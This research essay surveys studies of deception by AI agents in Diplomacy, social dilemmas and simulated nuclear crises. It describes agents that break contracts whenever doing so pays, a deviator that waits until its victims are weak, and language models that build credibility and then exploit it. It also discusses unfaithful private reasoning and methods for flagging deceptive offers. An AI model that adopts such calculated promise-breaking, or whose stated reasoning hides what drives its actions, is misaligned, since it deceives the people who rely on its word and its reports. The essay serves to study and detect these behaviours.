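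*Should I Trust You?* scores a proposal on three aspects of deception, which it calls bait, switch and edge. Researchers could score CICERO's own proposals the same way without settling what CICERO intended. High scores would show that CICERO tended to make offers that would work as traps, though a player can make such an offer in good faith.

### What private notes can show about a language model

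Language-model players have no list of orders that determines what they say. The closest equivalent is their private writing, such as a diary entry or the reasoning before a move. If a model playing France privately writes "promise Italy peace, then take Rome", then promises peace and takes Rome, its behavior fits the traditional definition of a lie, at least outwardly. The note has to come before the promise, because an entry written afterward, like Kimi-K2's diary entry about threatening Italy from Tuscany, can't show what the model planned when it made the promise.

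Even a note written before the orders may not describe what produced them. Park and colleagues cite work on unfaithful reasoning, in which a model explained at length why it suspected a particular person of a crime, but measurements showed that it had chosen its suspects by race. A Diplomacy model could likewise attack Italy because the prompt listed an undefended Italian centre, but write that it had lost faith in the alliance. A model may also break a promise without having written in a note that it would.

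In Shi and colleagues' 2026 experiments, models' private plans were much more useful for predicting broken announcements in some cases than in others. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, reading the plans would have revealed most of the breaks in advance. But in the game where one player has to make a sacrifice for the group, anyone reading GPT-5.2's plans would usually have expected it to keep its word when it was about to break it.

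GPT-5.2 may have changed its plan in response to the other agents' announcements, or its stated plan may never have had much influence on its actions. Researchers could test this by rerunning the final step without those announcements. If GPT-5.2 still departed from its plan, the announcements can't have been the reason.

Another view is that a language model only plays a role, here a ruthless Diplomacy player, and so doesn't mean what it says. Park and colleagues reply that this changes little, because a model can learn to adopt deceptive roles. The comparison with acting is also limited, because an actor's audience knows that the lines are part of a play, while Italy has to use what France says to decide whether to move its armies.

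A more direct test would be to edit the model's diary. Duffy and colleagues' harness feeds the diary back to the model when it chooses orders, and can replay the same turn many times. Researchers could take a turn on which France wrote that it would betray Italy, and change only that entry, so that it said France would keep its promise. If France then usually kept the promise, the entry would be working much like CICERO's intent, and would be good evidence of what the model was going to do. If France attacked as often as it did with the original entry, the diary would be weak evidence of why it broke its promise.

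## What does inconsistency cost an agent, and when does it pay?

An agent that breaks a promise often benefits that turn but may lose other players' help later. In simulated Diplomacy games, agents that broke agreements whenever doing so looked beneficial won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them. That advantage disappeared when most of the other players retaliated, and an agent tuned for those conditions kept more than 99% of its agreements.

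### The failed attack and the lost trust

Suppose England promises to support Germany's attack on Sweden but orders its fleet in Norway to hold. The attack fails, and Germany has wasted a turn that its fleet could have used to guard Denmark. Later, Germany stops relying on England's promises, even when England means them.

How soon Germany stops depends on what it stands to win and lose. With invented numbers, a supported attack on Sweden adds 0.05 to Germany's expected score compared with staying at home, and an unsupported attack takes away 0.02. If p is the chance that England keeps its word, attacking is worthwhile when

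0.05p > 0.02(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 29%. If the broken promise lowers Germany's estimate of p from 60% to 25%, Germany will turn down England's next offer. If that offer was sincere, the refusal costs Germany 0.05.

Germany suffers both harms whether or not England meant to mislead it. Since Germany can't tell a lie from a change of mind or a mistake, it has reason to trust England less in all three cases. An apology may help, but it doesn't show that England was honest, because a liar would apologise too.

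England also loses when it next needs German support. Breaking the promise pays England if

g > qL

where g is what it gains this turn, q is the chance that Germany responds, and L is what the response costs England over the rest of the game. CICERO's planner left out most of L, because it did not model how its messages affected later relationships. An agent can also lose trust without breaking its word, since players marked far more of CICERO's messages as lies than experts could confirm.

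### Agreements that nobody can break

Kramár and colleagues measured these losses in Diplomacy with agents that make formal agreements. They started with agents that played without talking. Each had a policy network, which suggests likely actions, and a value network, which estimates each player's chance of winning. To choose a move, an agent samples some candidate actions, simulates what the other players might do at the same time, and picks the candidate with the best average result.

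The team then added contracts. A contract is a pair of restricted action sets, D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ contains the actions that player i may take on the next turn and Rⱼ those that player j may take. If England agrees to support Germany into Sweden, England's set contains only actions that include this support order. Any action outside the set violates the contract, but the contracts were binding at first, so agents could not choose one.

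Agents reach contracts through one of two protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only contract is peace, which forbids each player to move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit do either. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it improves the agent's own chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.

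Under Propose-Choose, a contract lists every order that the two players will give. Each agent can offer one contract to each of the others and then picks one from all the offers it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they settle on the same contract, so a greedy offer will probably lose to a better one from someone else. Agents therefore score contracts with the Nash bargaining solution, which favours the largest product of the two players' gains:

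(dᵢ − dᵢ⁰)(dⱼ − dⱼ⁰)

Here dᵢ is player i's chance of winning under the contract, and dᵢ⁰ is its chance without the contract, allowing for deals it might make with others. Suppose England and Germany would each have a 14% chance without a deal. A contract that raises England to 20% and Germany to 15% scores 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006. One that raises both to 17% scores 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, so it ranks higher, even though their combined chance of winning is 34% rather than 35%.

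Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, because each had more possible partners.

### What an agent gains by breaking them

Next, the team let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator negotiates as usual and then chooses its move as if it had agreed to nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partners will keep their contracts. It compares its best action overall with its best action that respects its own contracts, and breaks a contract whenever doing so has a higher estimated value, however small the difference.

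If Germany has agreed to send its fleet to Sweden, a Conditional Deviator playing England can count on the fleet not guarding Denmark. The agent then takes Denmark if it estimates that doing so is even slightly better than giving the promised support.

Both kinds of deviator beat the agents that kept their contracts. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. (The paper's introduction gives "almost three times" for deviators with simple algorithms, but its results attach the figure to Conditional Deviators, not to the Simple Deviator.)

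The agents they beat never learned from a broken contract. After losing Denmark, Germany would sign another contract with England on the next turn and believe it, so q was zero in the inequality above. The result shows how much an agent gains from breaking promises when there is no later penalty, which isn't the case when playing against people.

### What retaliation changes

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent that do respond. After a player breaks a contract with it, a Binary Negotiator makes no more agreements with that player for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the offender lose. Until then it has maximised Vᵢ, its own estimated chance of winning. Afterwards it maximises

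Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vⱼ is the offender's chance of winning. The team set α to 1, so lowering the offender's chance by a point is worth as much to the agent as raising its own by a point.

With invented numbers, Germany's choice after an English betrayal might look like this:

| Germany's move | Germany's chance of winning | England's chance of winning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand southward | 18% | 22% | −4 |
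| Attack England | 16% | 13% | +3 |

An ordinary agent expands southward. A Sanctioning Agent attacks England, giving up two points of its own to take nine from England.

Binary Negotiators either beat the Conditional Deviators or greatly reduced their advantage. Sanctioning Agents did better still, and when they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Neither defence puts an agent at a disadvantage among agents that keep their word, because both types act like ordinary negotiators until another agent breaks a contract with them.

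A Sanctioning Agent responds to any action outside the agreed set, whatever the other player's reason for it. This was safe in these games, where contracts were unambiguous and nobody wrote an order by mistake. Language-model players often get support orders wrong, so the same rule would start conflicts among them over notation mistakes.

### Waiting for the right moment

A cleverer deviator might wait until retaliation can't hurt it. The team tested this with a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above one threshold and the strength of those who could retaliate is below another. From then on, it plays as a Conditional Deviator. The team tried a grid of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents and looked for the pair that won most often.

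| Best Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Extra wins relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The agent broke its contracts late, when its victims were weak and had little time left to respond. The 53% win rate is well above the average of about 14% in a seven-player game, but the agent might have won many of those games even if it had kept its contracts.

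Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the others, or about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The team ran over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds. If those games were independent and each had one winner, the margin of error on the ratio would be nearly 3%, and choosing the best pair from a grid makes a lucky result more likely. The edge may therefore be due to chance. The evidence that constant deviation fails against a majority of Sanctioning Agents is much stronger.

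### Why sanctioning is not fully stable

Even if the edge is real, what agents would learn from it matters more than its size. A population is in equilibrium when no member can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to equilibrium, for two reasons.

The first is that a Sanctioning Agent could win slightly more often by occasionally breaking a contract, as the Learned Deviator does. The second is that punishing hurts the punisher. In the table above, Germany gave up two points to punish England, while the other five players benefited from a weaker England without giving up anything. An agent that learns from its results could therefore stop punishing. With fewer agents punishing, breaking contracts would be more rewarding, and as more agents broke them, those still punishing would have to give up more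 to do it.

Cooperation can be fully stable in some simpler games, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players face each other again in the same position every round. In Diplomacy, a betrayed player may be too weak to matter by the next turn. The team suggests having agents play many games against the same opponents, or giving the agents reputations that carry over between games.

### An expert's case for CICERO's honesty

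CICERO's human opponents could respond as the defensive agents did, by refusing to cooperate or by hitting back. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop CICERO, gives this risk as the strategic reason for its honesty. In Dharna and colleagues' account, he says that a lie in Diplomacy "has to be done sparingly to be effective", because each one makes the other player less likely to trust you. Likewise, CICERO's excuse that it hadn't seen a message in time worked well only if CICERO didn't repeat it to the same player.

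Zijlstra also describes a successful betrayal by Diplodocus, Meta's agent for games without talk. Zijlstra was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Austria's home centres early in the game. It then seemed to make amends by repeatedly supporting Austrian units that didn't need it. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched "a crippling attack". Austria could do little to retaliate, so L was small. This is only one game, but the Learned Deviator waited for the same kind of opportunity.

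### Mistakes, and messages that repair them

Automatic retaliation works badly when agents make mistakes. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied this in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, using copies of Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small Google language model, to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of 30 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The software reversed 10% of the chosen actions at random, so a player who saw a defection could not tell whether it was deliberate.

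In one game without messages, one of two agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating. In a game with messages, both agents in a similar pair defected in rounds 16 and 17. One announced its defection but said it hoped to cooperate from then on, and both were cooperating again by round 18. Messages raised the chance of such agents cooperating again after a mutual defection, from 9% to 22% across all the games.

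The messages helped because they were usually true. Ordinary agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents instructed to deceive broke 84%. A deceiver outscored the ordinary agent it played, averaging 1.69 points a round to 1.55, but did worse than two ordinary agents playing each other, which averaged 2.33 each. The same can happen in Diplomacy, where gaining on one neighbour is of limited use if two other players are cooperating well.

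Deception benefited the deceiver much more in a four-player game. Each agent either harvested apples from a shared supply or did unrewarded cleaning that kept the supply going. A deceiver playing with three agents instructed to be benevolent earned 7.13 points a round with messages and 3.76 without. The other three averaged 1.38 with messages and 2.14 without. They could not punish the deceiver by refusing to clean without also destroying their own supply, so L was small, and the deceiver's reassuring messages raised its score.

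The group's total income also rose when messages were allowed, from 10.18 to 11.27. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) classifies broken promises by their effect on the breaker's payoff and on the group's welfare. By those measures, this deceiver's promises would look harmless, although three of the four players became poorer.

Repetition also affected how often models kept their word in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. The trust scores that the Claude agents gave one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92 out of 5. But in the game where somebody has to make a sacrifice for the group, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 33% by the fifth, perhaps because it had learned that others would volunteer. As with the apples, the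 agents who made the sacrifice could not stop those who didn't from benefiting.

Experience did not always protect the listener either. When Shi and colleagues put different models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and were still there in the tenth.

### Does talk make agents steadier?

A partner is easier to work with if its behaviour doesn't change from one round to the next. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari tested whether non-binding messages make behaviour more consistent in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026). Four small open models played ten-round games in pairs, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. The four games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one in which the players' interests coincide.

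Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, average payoffs also rose by 0.40 to 1.04 points a round, depending on the game, on a scale from 0 to 5, as play shifted toward mutual cooperation.

The headline figure needs careful reading because two of the models, Qwen and Granite, alternated between actions almost every round when they had no messages, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages stopped this alternation, but they reduced switching by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. When the researchers replaced Falcon's latest message with unrelated facts, such as the colour of the sky, switching fell by about as much as it did with a real message. The experiment also measured whether agents repeated their actions, not whether they kept their promises, so an agent that promised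 to cooperate and then defected in every round would count as perfectly consistent.

In a second test, more relevant to trust, the researchers varied both the partner's last action and its next message, which proposed either mutual benefit or self-interest. After a cooperative action, the selfish message made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch than the friendly message did. After an uncooperative action, the selfish message made it 24.3 points less likely to switch. Granite showed the same reversal. The message's effect on these models evidently depended on what the partner had just done. Breaking a promise can hurt a player later only if other agents take its past actions into account in this way.

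### How a reputation helped win a nuclear crisis

Payne gave models more time to build reputations and more reason to use them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival states through 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model declared an action and chose the one it would actually take, and the two could differ. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on a scale hidden from the models.

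Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had declared on 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so on 50%. Opponents rated Claude's and GPT-5.2's recent signals as highly credible about half the time, and Gemini's only 21% of the time.

Payne breaks the rate down by stakes only for Claude:

| Level of escalation | Matched its signal | Less aggressive than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
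| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Claude's opponents never adapted, although their record of past turns showed the pattern. The steep fall in matching fits this reading. The direction of the mismatches is weaker evidence, because Payne seems to group turns by the action Claude took. Most possible signals are milder than a very aggressive action, so when the two differ, the action will usually be the more aggressive. Payne also quotes a passage in which Claude supposedly acknowledges the strategy, but Claude is explaining there why it went beyond the action it *predicted from its opponent*, not beyond its own signal.

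GPT-5.2's honesty did not help it in games without a deadline. It showed the restraint it signalled, so its opponents learned that they could attack it safely, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games.

One of those games, against Gemini, shows how a reputation can pay off at the end:

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | Action it chose | What happened |
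|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1,000 |

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as building a pattern over 18 turns of signalling more escalation than it carried out. Before the last turn, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's "say-do" gaps and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign instead, and the simulation's random accidents turned it into all-out nuclear war.

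On turn 19, the decisive turn, GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had declared. The strike still surprised Gemini, because GPT-5.2's earlier choices had not matched its declarations and Gemini had come to expect a mismatch. A count of broken announcements would not include turn 19. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this or changed its behaviour as the deadline approached.

The accidents show again that an unintended mismatch harms the opponent. They occurred in 86% of the games, and only the player who had one knew it was an accident. Some models tried to take advantage of this. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and described this as an opportunity.

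### Testing an offer before accepting it

A player who receives an offer need not wait for a betrayal to find out whether the sender is reliable. *Should I Trust You?* uses CICERO's value function to calculate three warning signs. Suppose England offers to support Germany into Sweden but could take Denmark instead, while Germany had been planning to bring its fleet home. With invented expected scores, the calculation is:

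| Sign | Question | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | How much does Germany gain by accepting, if England keeps its word? | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 |
| Switch | How much worse off is Germany after accepting, if England breaks its word? | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Edge | How much does England's attack gain from Germany's acceptance? | 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05 |

All three values are positive here, so the offer would work as a trap. A classifier uses these values and the message's wording to decide whether to flag it.

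In the test where the method missed 61 of 80 lies, it flagged only 20 of 1,000 messages, but 19 of those were lies, a precision of 0.95. A language model that judged the messages directly found 55% of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all messages, which would make its warnings useless during a game. On a larger set of games, where reviewers compared flagged offers with the sender's final orders, the method's precision fell to 0.73.

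The first test produced one false alarm, about an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. The team has not yet tested whether warnings help people during live games.

### Where the results agree

Honesty benefited agents in these experiments when the other player could notice a broken promise and punish it. Sanctioning Agents punished by attacking, and partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting. Agents benefited from deception when one of those conditions was missing. The original contract-keepers never reacted, the apple-pickers' companions could not exclude one player, and the Learned Deviator's victims were too weak to respond.

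GPT-5.2's opponents attacked because they believed its signals of restraint. An honest promise of support is useful in Diplomacy because it gives the listener a reason to cooperate, but an honest sign that a player won't fight back can invite an attack.

In Diplomacy, this favours keeping promises to strong neighbours early in the game and makes late promises to weak neighbours the least reliable. The experiments with small language models may make honesty look more useful than it is in Diplomacy, because players in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and cheap-talk studies didn't know which round would be the last. Diplomacy players can see when someone is close to 18 centres, and in a game with an agreed end date they know exactly when retaliation will no longer be possible.
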